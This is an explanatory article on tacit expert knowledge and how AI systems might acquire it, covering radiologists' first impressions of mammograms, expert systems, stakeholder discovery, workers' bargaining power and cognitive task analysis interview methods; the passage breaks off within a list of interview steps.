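# Tacit expert knowledge and AI: can machines learn what experts cannot put into words?

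## What is tacit knowledge, and why does AI need it?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group can use in practice but has not put into words, or cannot. Its opposite, explicit knowledge, is expressed in words, rules, diagrams or numbers that someone else can use. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers use both, and people who build AI systems for those professions need both. They can find much of the explicit knowledge in textbooks and manuals, but they have to get the tacit knowledge from experts, who often cannot say what it is.

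Radiologists who read mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening, often report that an image immediately looks wrong, before they have found anything in it. Jeremy Wolfe, who directs a laboratory on visual attention, quoted them as saying "I just know it's bad" in WBUR's *Radiologists Can Detect Subtle Breast Cancer In Split Second, Study Finds* (2016). Wolfe helped test this feeling in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016). Experienced radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second before it was covered. They then rated how sure they were that the woman needed further examination and marked where they thought the problem was on an outline of the breast. Their ratings were right about 75 percent of the time, by Wolfe's account, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but the locations they marked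 were no more accurate than chance.

The radiologists did better than guessing even when they could not see the cancer. The team scored them on d′, a measure of how well an observer tells two kinds of image apart, on which 0 means guessing. They scored 1.16 when the breast in view contained the cancer, and 0.59 when they saw only the woman's other breast, which had no visible lesion. The cue seems to be in the fine texture of the whole breast, because blurring the image cut the score to 0.26, while an image reduced to its fine detail still gave 0.79. Evans and colleagues found no sign that the cue was tissue density, and they ruled out a mismatch between left and right because one breast was enough. Wolfe admitted that the team was not sure exactly what the cue was.

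Two later studies qualify this account slightly. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, point out that radiologists who failed to beat chance may still have had some idea of the location. In their experiment, many of the clicks counted as misses carried rough information about where the mass was. The skill also varies between experts. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested 23 readers, and 20 of them could pick out women who would later develop cancer from earlier scans with no visible sign of it. The effect on these early scans was small. The study measured it by AUC, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The median reader scored about 0.81 on scans with a cancer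 in them and about 0.56 on the early ones.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave tacit knowledge its name. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a face they know among a million others, but usually cannot say how they do it. His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) used the examples of cycling and swimming. A person can truthfully claim to know how to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance.

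The slogan is ambiguous. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that "cannot tell" might mean that a person cannot tell everything at one particular time, or that some of what they know can never be put into words. The difference matters to anyone who wants to put an expert's judgement into a machine, because better interviews would solve only the first problem.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has done the most to distinguish these possibilities. In the 1970s he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that nobody succeeded using written sources alone. Every scientist who succeeded had spent time with someone who already had a working laser. Collins (2010) later argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that the word "tacit" had been used for three different things, which he called relational, somatic and collective.

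Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, mentions secrecy and the ordinary case where the expert does not realise what the other person needs to know. One example is the knowledge behind PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how it ran on 55 rules that engineers had drawn out of one physiologist and that no medical textbook recorded. One rule, roughly, is that if the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways and at least a mild defect in passing gas into the blood, and two measures of lung volume exceed their predicted values by stated amounts, then there is strong evidence of emphysema. Making relational knowledge explicit means writing sentences like that one, which a stranger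 can apply without meeting the physiologist.

In the laser story, the length of one electrical lead turned out to matter, and early builders got it right by copying a working design without knowing that it was important. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this hardly counts as tacit knowledge, since nobody seems to have known it in any sense. The objection looks sound. It also means that questioning those scientists could not have revealed the fact about the lead, and somebody had to look at what they built.

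Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, including that of the trained eye and brain. The radiologist's first glance fits this category best. It is less obvious what would count as making such knowledge explicit, because an accurate description may still be useless to a human being. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle relates the curve a rider must steer to the speed and the angle of lean. No cyclist could use it, but Collins remarks that a robot with fast enough reactions might.

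Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, collected ratings of 4,191 mammograms from 13 expert readers, who saw each image for half a second, and averaged the ratings for each image. They then computed 130 measures of brightness and texture, and trained a model to tell the quarter of images that looked most abnormal to the readers from the quarter that looked least abnormal. It reached an AUC of 0.79. Leaving out the middle half of the images makes the task easier, so this figure somewhat overstates the model's ability. A handful of the measures, such as the spread and lopsidedness of the pixel brightness, contributed most to the predictions. These measures partly describe what makes a mammogram look abnormal at first glance, which the radiologists could not put into words.

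Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by living or working in it. Collins's standard example is language. His example from professional work is the master baker. He argues that a machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Cancer screening requires a similar judgement. Evans and colleagues put the North American recall rate at about 10 percent and the share of screened women with cancer at about 0.3 percent. Out of 1,000 women, then, radiologists call back about 100, and at least 97 of those have no cancer. Whether that is too many depends on what radiologists, patients and health services have come to accept, not on anything in the images. A written threshold would make part of this explicit, but people would still have to judge when to depart from it and when to change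 it. Collins thinks that relational and somatic knowledge can become explicit in principle, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee", and he bases his argument about the limits of machines on this view.

He also insists that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. An expert who says "I just know" may be describing any of them, or a mixture, so the builder cannot tell from the remark alone whether to ask again, measure something or go and watch.

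### From written rules to learned examples

PUFF was an expert system. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, use that term for programs that solve problems by applying a substantial body of knowledge about a specialised field. This was among the most promising branches of AI in the 1970s and 1980s, and it rested on the view, held by Feigenbaum, that a program's power came mainly from the specialist knowledge it contained and only secondarily from general reasoning. PUFF illustrates this view. Its reasoning machinery came from MYCIN, a program about infectious diseases, with the rules about infections removed, and the engineers had to add the knowledge of a lung physiologist.

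They did it by working through 100 cases with him. They wrote down a rule, ran more cases, and showed him what went wrong. The gaps and inconsistencies in his knowledge sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated him. On 150 new cases, the finished program agreed with expert diagnoses about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly one counted a match. Feigenbaum drew the hopeful lesson that although the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", a patient second person can uncover that knowledge, as long as the two work on many specific problems and don't talk in generalities.

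All this took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time. Few projects can have been so lucky, since PUFF had a narrow task, a single expert, and patient data that instruments had already recorded as numbers. Gavrilova and Andreeva, in *Knowledge elicitation techniques in a knowledge management context*, write that in general engineers soon found it slow and expensive to get enough good knowledge from experts to build a robust system, and that the experts were busy and their time was expensive. This was the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", a phrase that goes back to Feigenbaum. By 1986 Bobrow and colleagues were already warning of unrealistic expectations.

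Systems that learn from examples avoid the bottleneck. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, contrasts older programs, whose makers interviewed experts and turned the answers into code, with neural networks. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that produces a guess for each example, and training shifts the numbers to make better guesses more likely. The expert supplies verdicts and no longer has to explain them. For example, Bullock, Xu and Rajapakshe (2026), in *Radiomics-based mammographic abnormality identification via radiologist annotations*, trained simpler statistical models on 1,604 mammograms. A radiologist had outlined the suspicious area on each one, and the models did not need the radiologist's reasons for the outline.

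Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that many AI systems are "black boxes", meaning that people cannot see how they arrive at their outputs. If such a system learns to recognise a tumour, it acquires the expert's skill without making it explicit, so nobody can read the skill, teach it to a trainee or check it line by line.

Current work centres on language models, which are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. A prompt is the written instructions and material that a user or developer gives the model for a task. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. Unlike a prompt, it changes the model itself. An expert label is an expert's recorded verdict on one case, such as "recall" or "normal", which developers use to train or test a model. A rubric is a written list of criteria,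 often with points attached, for grading an answer.

A rubric or the instructions in a prompt can contain only what somebody has managed to write down, but labels can record a judgement that nobody has ever explained. This is why labels matter so much for tacit knowledge.

The old problem returns with language models, because they have learned mostly from what people wrote, and what experts never wrote down reaches them indirectly at best. Sarah O'Connor, in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), argues that the knowledge that would make AI really powerful in many workplaces is still in employees' heads. She compares current efforts to extract it with those of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who sent managers onto American factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks early in the twentieth century. This unwritten knowledge sometimes adds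 to what a machine can find for itself. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that the first glance at a mammogram adds evidence to what people or machines get from a detailed inspection.

### Three routes from expert to machine

The oldest method is elicitation, in which an analyst draws out an expert's knowledge through questions, tasks or observation. The analyst then writes it up in a form a machine can use. PUFF's engineers worked this way, and psychologists have since developed more careful methods, called cognitive task analysis.

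Alternatively, a language model can interview the expert in the analyst's place. The main attraction is cost, since the analyst's hours were part of the bottleneck and software can interview many experts at once. But the method still depends on what the interviewer can get the expert to say.

The remaining route is for a machine to learn from records of what experts do, such as their decisions, conversations or actions, without asking them for their reasons. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that although experts may be unable to state their tacit knowledge, it shapes their behaviour, so a language model can learn it from that behaviour and write it out as steps that a novice can follow. These are two separate claims, because a model might learn the judgement but fail to describe it, or write a plausible description that does not match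 what it learned.

A model that learns from experts' behaviour can also learn their mistakes. Siviengphanom and colleagues trained one version of their mammogram model only on images of women who turned out to be free of cancer. It predicted which of those healthy breasts would look abnormal to the experts with an AUC of 0.82, slightly better than the version trained on all the images. It therefore learned the experts' false alarms at least as readily as the rest of their judgement. This suited the research question, but a hospital would not want a model that repeats those false alarms.

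Professionals need to know both how to do a task well and what they ought to do. Spotting a tumour takes the first kind of knowledge, and a later scan or biopsy can show whether the radiologist was right. Deciding how many healthy women it is acceptable to frighten for each cancer found takes the second kind, as does deciding whether to tell a patient about a hunch when no lesion is visible. Professional norms like these can't be checked with a scan or biopsy. Similarly, a lawyer may know how to keep a damaging document out of sight and also know that the other side is entitled to see it.

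Much of this second sort of knowledge is also tacit, and a good deal of it is collective in Collins's sense. He argues that people get their basic moral understanding from their upbringing, and that because language models have no upbringing, developers have to add the ethics afterwards. Whether or not he is right, a record of decisions shows only what professionals did. If they routinely take shortcuts that their profession disapproves of, a model trained on the record can't learn of the disapproval from it.

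## Who holds the knowledge, and why would they share it?

All three routes begin with stakeholder discovery, which means finding out who holds relevant knowledge, who will use a system and whom it will affect. Interviewers have to know whom to interview, and a model that learns from decisions has to be trained on those of people worth copying. The people identified must also be willing to help, and they may have good reasons to refuse.

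### Building the list

Analysts usually start from the roles that obviously matter. For software that reads mammograms, these would include radiologists, the technicians who take the images and the managers who would pay for the software. Shape of Code's *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (2013) lists the people whose opinions software projects usually take into account: those who influence the funding, customers, experts in the subject, anyone who can make the work succeed or fail, and end users, who on large projects are often a long way from the people paying. It helps to list roles before names, because some roles have no obvious volunteer. For a security card system, Shape of Code mentions the person in charge of the library, a student representative who cares about privacy, and a criminal who wants to know how easy the card is to get around. No project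 will interview the criminal, so someone else has to consider the system from the criminal's point of view.

GÉANT, which runs Europe's shared research network, advises its project teams to look at similar earlier projects and for a dominant stakeholder, meaning whoever has the most interest in the outcome. The University of Twente's *Expert Recommendations*, part of a digital health toolkit, suggests asking experts in the field to nominate people.

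The analyst then asks each person whom else to ask, and asks the people they name the same question, a method called snowball sampling. A radiologist might name the colleague who gets the difficult cases, and that colleague might name the nurse who phones women to ask them to return. As the list grows, the analyst notes what each person knows, whether they will use the system, how it would affect them and whether they could block it. One person can fit several of these categories, but if a category stays empty, the analyst has probably missed somebody.

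The analyst stops when further interviews add no new names. Even then the list is provisional, and GÉANT tells its teams to publish it and update it from time to time. Publishing it lets people notice that they are missing.

A list made this way soon becomes too long to treat everyone on it equally. In a well-known paper on management theory, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) proposed that three attributes decide a stakeholder's salience, or how much attention managers pay to them. Stakeholders have power if they can make the organisation do what they want, legitimacy if other people regard their claim as proper, and urgency if the claim matters a great deal to them and cannot wait. Managers tend to overlook people with only one attribute, expect to deal with those who have two, and give priority to those who have all three.

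Women who attend breast screening, for example, have a legitimate and often urgent claim to accurate software, but little power over what a hospital buys. In the model, such people are "dependent" because they need somebody more powerful to take up their cause. A regulator has power and legitimacy, and becomes the top priority as soon as something goes wrong.

The model is of limited use here because none of its three attributes is knowledge. A technician who has noticed that images from one machine tend to mislead readers may have no power and no pressing claim, so a project that ranked people only by salience would consult that technician last.

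### Letting stakeholders rank each other

*StakeNet* (Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein, 2010) extends snowball sampling to rank people as well as find them. Stakeholders recommend others and rate how much influence each one should have. The method then builds a network, with people as points and recommendations as links, and ranks the people using standard network measures.

The simplest measure counts how many recommendations a person receives. PageRank, which Google's founders invented to rank web pages, gives more weight to recommendations from people who have high scores themselves. Two recommendations from people whom everybody mentions can outweigh five from people whom nobody mentions. Betweenness counts how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. It picks out people who connect groups that otherwise have little contact, and they are good people to ask for more names.

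The test case was a project at University College London that replaced separate access systems, such as those for the library and the fitness centre, with a single card for 30,000 users. The card had been in use for two years, so Lim could use the complete project documents and interviews to compile a reference list of the people who had really mattered. The list contained 85 people. Snowball sampling started from 22 names and reached 127 after four rounds.

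Lim and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 68 stakeholders and reported that StakeNet had high recall (it missed few of the people it should have found) and ranked them accurately. Shape of Code reanalysed the data and got respectable but less impressive results for the ranking. It used rank correlation, where 1 means that two lists are in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The correlation between the network's ranking of roles and the reference ranking was between 0.46 and 0.72, depending on the measure and on how Lim had collected the names, with a margin of error of about ±0.2.

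These correlations cover only roles that appeared in both lists, so they don't account for the people the method missed. The method also named at least 42 people who were not on the reference list, since it named 127 and the list had only 85. Naming too many people is probably better than missing some, because an unnecessary interview takes an hour and leaving out a stakeholder can do much more harm.

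Shape of Code points out a more serious problem, which is hindsight. The stakeholders made their recommendations after the project had finished, when they already knew whose opinions had mattered. A team starting a project wouldn't know this.

### Why a missing person is hard to notice

Lim and colleagues also found that the card project had overlooked a critical role, and that this omission had significantly harmed the project. Even a competent team could make this mistake. The team gets its requirements from the people on its list and then tests the system against those requirements, so the system can pass every test and still fail someone the team never consulted.

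Snowball sampling finds a missing person only if somebody already on the list knows them and thinks to name them. If the radiologists never deal with the clinic that examines recalled women, the interviews will stop producing new names before anyone mentions the clinic, and the list will look finished. The problem gets worse with size. *A comprehensive approach to identifying key stakeholders in complicated software ecosystems* uses the example of Microsoft's customer-management software, which has thousands of direct customers and hundreds of partner companies, and asks how the person in charge of its requirements could know they had found every critical stakeholder. One partial check is to start a second chain of interviews elsewhere in the organisation and see whether it leads to the same people.

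A team can also ask the wrong people first and pick up a mistaken idea of the problem. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran describe four years of fieldwork with AI developers at a large fashion company they call Weave. In July 2021 the developers began work on a tool to improve the ratio of sales to payroll costs in about 180 shops. They did not know whom to ask, so they went to the finance managers, who tracked this ratio and happened to work in the same office.

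The finance managers could see that shops with similar sales had very different payroll costs. They didn't know why, but suspected that some store managers were bad at planning staff rotas. The developers had no better information, so they accepted this explanation and decided to build a rota-planning tool. They then had to learn how rotas were made, which the finance managers could not tell them.

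When the developers did speak to people in the shops, they got partial and conflicting accounts. They went back and forth between groups to compare them, but after several rounds they still weren't sure how store managers made decisions or what kind of tool would help. Senior management eventually told them to stop. The finance managers may have been right about some of the shops, but nobody at head office could tell.

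### Sending software to ask around

Following a trail of recommendations through a company is tedious, and software might do it more cheaply. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, a program that uses a language model to choose its own next step. The agent was built to find out what the columns in a company's data table meant and how people might use them.

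The agent started with the table's name, its column names and the company's organisation chart. It did not know who talked to whom informally. It began with a randomly chosen employee at the bottom of the hierarchy, asked a question, revised its description of the table and scored the result out of 10. It then decided whether to continue with the same employee or move on. If an employee mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent went to that colleague next.

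The companies and their employees were simulated. One person in each company started out knowing everything about the table, and the facts spread through the staff like infections, with each column treated as a separate disease. The rate at which people passed on a fact declined over time as β(t) = β₀e^(−γt), where β₀ is the starting rate and γ sets how quickly it declines. This left the facts unevenly distributed among the staff. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small language model, played each employee from a written description of their personality, what they knew and what they thought their colleagues knew.

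Zuin and colleagues ran 864 simulations, and in 820 (94.9 percent) the agent's final description mentioned every column. The agent had the column names from the start and a mention did not have to be accurate, so other scores give a better idea of quality. A language model compared the descriptions with the originals and gave them an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.65 for coherence. The agent's average score for its own work fell from 7.43 to 6.75 when it could see the original description.

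The agent often managed without the one employee who knew everything. It reached that employee in 48 percent of runs in companies of 20 people and only 14 percent in companies of 200, yet the final scores it gave its own work were only slightly lower in the large companies (7.13 on average, against 7.57). Informal contacts reduced the average number of conversations it needed from about 36 in companies without any to about 15 in those with the most. If real companies work similarly, an analyst can piece together some kinds of knowledge from several people who each know a little.

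However, the simulated employees' knowledge was easy to collect because somebody had already put it into words. In Collins's terms, it was at most relational. The simulated employees were also never too busy to talk or worried about losing their jobs. Zuin and colleagues have begun testing the agent with real employees at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where the researchers work. They say that early results show better documentation, but give no figures.

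A stronger language model would probably hold better conversations than GPT-4o mini did. It could also suggest typical roles for a first stakeholder list, since plenty of published text describes who does what in a hospital or a bank. People inside the organisation would still have to tell it who actually does the work, and give it their time.

### Getting experts to cooperate

The Weave developers had trouble getting even that. They sorted the shops into nine groups and picked one store manager from each, although some of the developers doubted nine interviews would be enough. Neither they nor the finance managers who had been their first contacts had authority over these store managers. For each interview they had to go through a regional manager and then a district manager, and they eventually reached five of the nine. On a visit to a shop in Los Angeles they waited almost half an hour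 and then saw only an assistant manager, because the manager was busy with the window displays. Planning rotas was a small part of a store manager's job, so a tool for it was not worth much of their time.

The same developers had done much better with an earlier project, which began in May 2020. Executives wanted a tool to help decide how much of each product to send to each shop. Ten employees, called allocators, made these decisions, and all reported to the same person. He emailed each of them and told them to offer the developers times for interviews. The allocators soon did more than he had told them to, asking about progress and making specific suggestions about what the tool should do. The tool was a success, and people across the company used it.

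Narayanan and colleagues explain the difference by how the company had organised the work. Allocation was the allocators' agreed responsibility and the main part of their job, and they all did it in much the same way. None of this was true of store managers and rotas. A comparison of two projects can't show which of these conditions mattered most, or whether the main difference was simply that ten people are easier to reach than 180. But it suggests that poor interviewing was not the main problem, because the same team had used the same methods successfully before.

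Earlier research reviewed by Narayanan and colleagues suggests that experts may hold back or obscure what they know if they fear they could lose power or their jobs by sharing it. The allocators had more to fear than the store managers, since the tool was meant for their main task, yet they were much more helpful. Perhaps they felt safe. One of them told the developers that with perfect sales forecasts the company "wouldn't need us anymore", but that it didn't have them. Someone who expected the forecasts to become very good might have been less open.

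Reluctance is also hard to recognise. A developer asked one allocator how they decided when to overrule the software's recommendation, and the allocator said it was hard to explain: "It's a feeling you get after doing this for a while." This may well have been true, but an expert who preferred to keep a method private could give the same answer. Skilled interviewers have techniques for helping people who struggle to explain what they do, but these work much less well when the person is unwilling.

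Orders are of limited use for the same reason. The allocators' boss could make them attend an interview, but he could not have made them say anything useful. Narayanan and colleagues add that when people without authority complain to an expert's manager, it often backfires because the expert sees the complaint as unfair.

### Who benefits when experts share?

O'Connor's comparison with Frederick Taylor, in The Straits Times, is mainly about power. Once Taylor's managers had written down the workers' rules of thumb, they could tell each worker what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take. Workers hated losing control over their work, and strikes broke out in places that adopted his methods. An expert today might reasonably worry about the same loss even if their job is secure, because they could end up following a system's instructions where they used to decide for themselves.

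O'Connor sees possible benefits for workers too. They could shape the tools to be useful, and if the company does well as a result, they may get more interesting work and higher pay. But they may think it safer to keep their knowledge to themselves and have the employer keep paying for it by the hour.

She concludes that many workers with knowledge that is hard to codify will have more bargaining power than they expect, because a company can't train its own AI systems on their judgement without their consent and active help. Some trade unionists are already discussing how to use this. She also concludes that companies will struggle if their staff distrust them or don't believe they will get a share of the gains.

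The first conclusion depends on how the company gets the knowledge. If it needs interviews or new labels from experts, it needs their cooperation. It may need much less if it already stores its employees' decisions or conversations. The call-centre software studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, for example, learned from records of past conversations. Experts' bargaining power may also be temporary, because once they have trained a good model, the company can keep using it without them, at least until the work changes. Workers who want something in return should therefore ask for it before the training starts.

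Ford recently found that it needed its experts. In SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, Charles Poon, who is in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" thought it could get a high-quality product by introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements. Those requirements were Ford's explicit knowledge, and they were not enough. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, Poon also said that some of the most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge in its automated systems. A stakeholder list made then would have included only current staff and missed these engineers.

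Over three years Ford hired about 350 veteran engineers, some former employees and others from its suppliers. They train younger staff, reprogram the AI tools and run mandatory meetings to look for design faults before production begins. In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of problems in new cars, up from tenth the year before.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from putting the engineers' knowledge into AI. O'Connor writes that they were there to train the machines, but this was only part of their work, and the design reviews rely on their judgement directly. The company's announcement, Ford (2026), mentions the reviews but not any failure of AI. According to the announcement, Ford had also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, brought suppliers into the design process earlier,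 and overhauled its software testing. Ford attributes the largest gains in the survey, which were in infotainment, to better software. It remains the most recalled carmaker in the United States, although its executives say that recalls lag behind improvements in quality.

Ford's case to its workers is that AI makes experience more valuable. A spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, that AI is "only as good as the people using it" and that the veterans are teaching the next generation. An employer can also argue that it paid for the years in which its experts learned their skills, and that unrecorded skills are lost when experts retire. But the veterans are a favourable example, because many of them had already left and Ford had to make them an offer. An employee told to document their work as part of their normal duties is in a weaker bargaining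 position.

Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, argued at the union's conference in the same month that workers should share in the money carmakers gain from automation, Rogelberg reports. Fain said workers had not been getting their share of rising productivity. He was talking about automation in general, but his argument is stronger when the automation depends on the workers' own knowledge.

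The law gives employers and workers different parts of this knowledge. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in whatever employees write as part of their job, which would include a manual or a set of instructions for an AI system, but copyright covers the wording and not the skill behind it. Faccenda Chicken v Fowler (1986), an English case, concerned a sales manager who had left to start a rival business. The Court of Appeal held that former employees must keep their old employer's trade secrets, but that this duty does not cover the ordinary skill and knowledge they acquired in the job. American trade secret law makes a similar distinction. Employment contracts often add confidentiality clauses or limits on working for competitors, and courts differ in how far they enforce these terms.

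An expert who leaves can usually take their tacit knowledge with them, while the company keeps the manuals, the labels and the trained model. Experts who help to record what they know or train a model with it are therefore giving their employer something it could not otherwise have kept. The employer can account for this in a contract, for example by paying experts for the continued use of the model as well as for the hours they spend training it.

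## What do experts leave out, and how do skilled interviewers recover it?

Experts who are willing to share what they know still leave much of it out, mostly without noticing. Maura Sullivan, a researcher in surgical education, and her colleagues measured these omissions in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). They filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 items that a learner needs to know: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

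On average, the teachers left out 71 percent of the clinical knowledge, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. They often named an action without explaining it, and said how to do it for only 13 percent of the actions on the list.

An interviewer then used cognitive task analysis with the three teachers. Speaking from memory without prompting, they covered 20 of the 46 items (44 percent). The interviewer's questions raised this to 31 (66 percent). The 11 added items were relational in Collins's terms, because the surgeons could state them once somebody asked the right question. Fifteen items, about a third of the list, were still missing.

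That third could overstate or understate how much surgeons leave out. Some of the items may be steps that a particular surgeon does differently or skips, since the list came from other people. But the true gap could also be larger, because the list came from interviews and contains only what at least one surgeon managed to say. Anything that none of them could put into words would not count as an omission.

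Good teachers leave things out too. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible.

| Surgeon | Steps named | Steps explained | Decisions described |
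|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One decision on the checklist was how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A trainee who hears this mentioned knows there is a decision to make, but still has to learn how hard is too hard. A surgeon could therefore mention everything on the checklist without passing on the skill.

Richard Clark, who worked on the colonoscopy study, found something similar with other colleagues in 2012. They asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons spoke from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one had a cognitive task analysis interview. *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation* (Morozova, Martindale and Currie, 2017) reports that surgeons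 who spoke from memory left out almost 70 percent of the information that novices need. The interview produced a much fuller description, but since only one surgeon had it, some of the difference may be due to that surgeon. All three studies are small and come from overlapping teams, but they all found a large gap.

### Why experts omit things and get them wrong

Experts leave things out mainly because practice has made them seem obvious. Peterson (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise*, gives the example of a driver turning across traffic at a busy junction. The driver has to decide when to slow down, how far to pull out and when to go, while watching the lights, the pedestrians and the other cars. After years of driving, these feel like common sense rather than decisions, so the driver is unlikely to mention them to a learner.

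*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) explains why experts leave steps out. People can report what is in short-term memory, which holds the small amount of information they are attending to at any moment. As a skill becomes automatic, they stop attending to its intermediate steps, so they have less to report. In one experiment the paper reviews, people learned pairs of words by using a third word to link them, and most could say afterwards that they had used the link. A group that practised the pairs ten more times reported the link less often.

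Experts may also give reasons that are wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a classic experiment in which people had to tie together two cords hanging from the ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. Most people could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. After they had been stuck for several minutes, the experimenter casually set a cord moving, and they typically got the idea within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the moving cord had helped. Some people had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it.

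Nisbett and Wilson also asked passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own judgements by picking a plausible cause rather than by recalling what happened in their minds. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be plausible too. For a doctor or a lawyer, the most plausible cause is often the one in the textbook. An interviewer who asks "why did you do that?" may therefore hear the textbook explanation and conclude that the expert used no tacit knowledge.

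This evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions of those influences were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Most participants were also students or shoppers doing unfamiliar tasks, and an expert with years of feedback may know more about their own judgement.

Ericsson and Simon replied that many of the questions in these studies invited people to guess. They described a boy who could predict from patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune, but said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed from the others. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong answer. By contrast, when people sorting cards stated their rule on each trial, they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

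On their account, reports are most reliable when people give them during the task or immediately afterwards, about one particular case and about something they attended to at the time. General questions such as "how do you do this?" and most questions about reasons force people to piece together an answer. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often report intermediate results. So "what did you notice?" is a better question than "why?", and the interviewer has to accept "I don't know" as an answer.

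### Talking through a case

*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) divides the work into three phases: getting knowledge from the expert, analysing it, and presenting it in a form others can use. *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis* (Yates and Feldon, 2011) found more than 100 methods for the first phase in the literature. A practitioner can do a great deal with about five of them.

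Think-aloud follows Ericsson and Simon's rules most closely. The analyst gives the expert a real or realistic case, such as a set of scans or a draft contract, and asks them to say whatever goes through their mind as they work. The expert should not explain or justify anything, because explaining takes extra thought and can change how they do the task. If they fall silent, the analyst says only "keep talking". Afterwards the analyst transcribes the recording, breaks it into short statements, and marks what the expert noticed, considered and decided.

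A think-aloud session can also show which decisions rely on tacit knowledge. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, researchers observed critical-care clinicians and had them think aloud about treating sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The clinicians said that guidelines largely settled some decisions, such as starting antibiotics when they first suspected sepsis, but that how much fluid to give was much more a matter of judgement. An analyst with only a few hours of a clinician's time should use them to ask about fluids.

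People under heavy mental load tend to stop talking, so a think-aloud recording often has the least detail where the task is hardest. The method also doesn't suit work that consists of talking, such as a consultation with a patient or a cross-examination, and it is little use for rare emergencies, because the analyst is unlikely to be there when one happens.

### Going back over one incident

For rare events, analysts mostly use the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. Klein had been studying fire commanders, who told him that they didn't make decisions. Peterson writes that experts often say this and believe they are only following procedure. Such experts can't usefully answer a general question about how they decide, so the method starts with an event they experienced.

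The interviewer goes over a single incident several times:

1. The expert picks an incident in which their skill made a difference and tells the story from start to finish. The interviewer tells it back to check that they have understood it.
2. Together they draw a timeline and mark each point where the expert's view of the situation changed, or where they could have acted differently.
3. The interviewer asks detailed questions about each of these points. What did you see or hear? What did you expect to happen next? What were you trying to achieve? Did it remind you of anything?
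4. The interviewer changes the story. What if the patient had been older? What would somebody with a year's experience have done, and what might they have missed?

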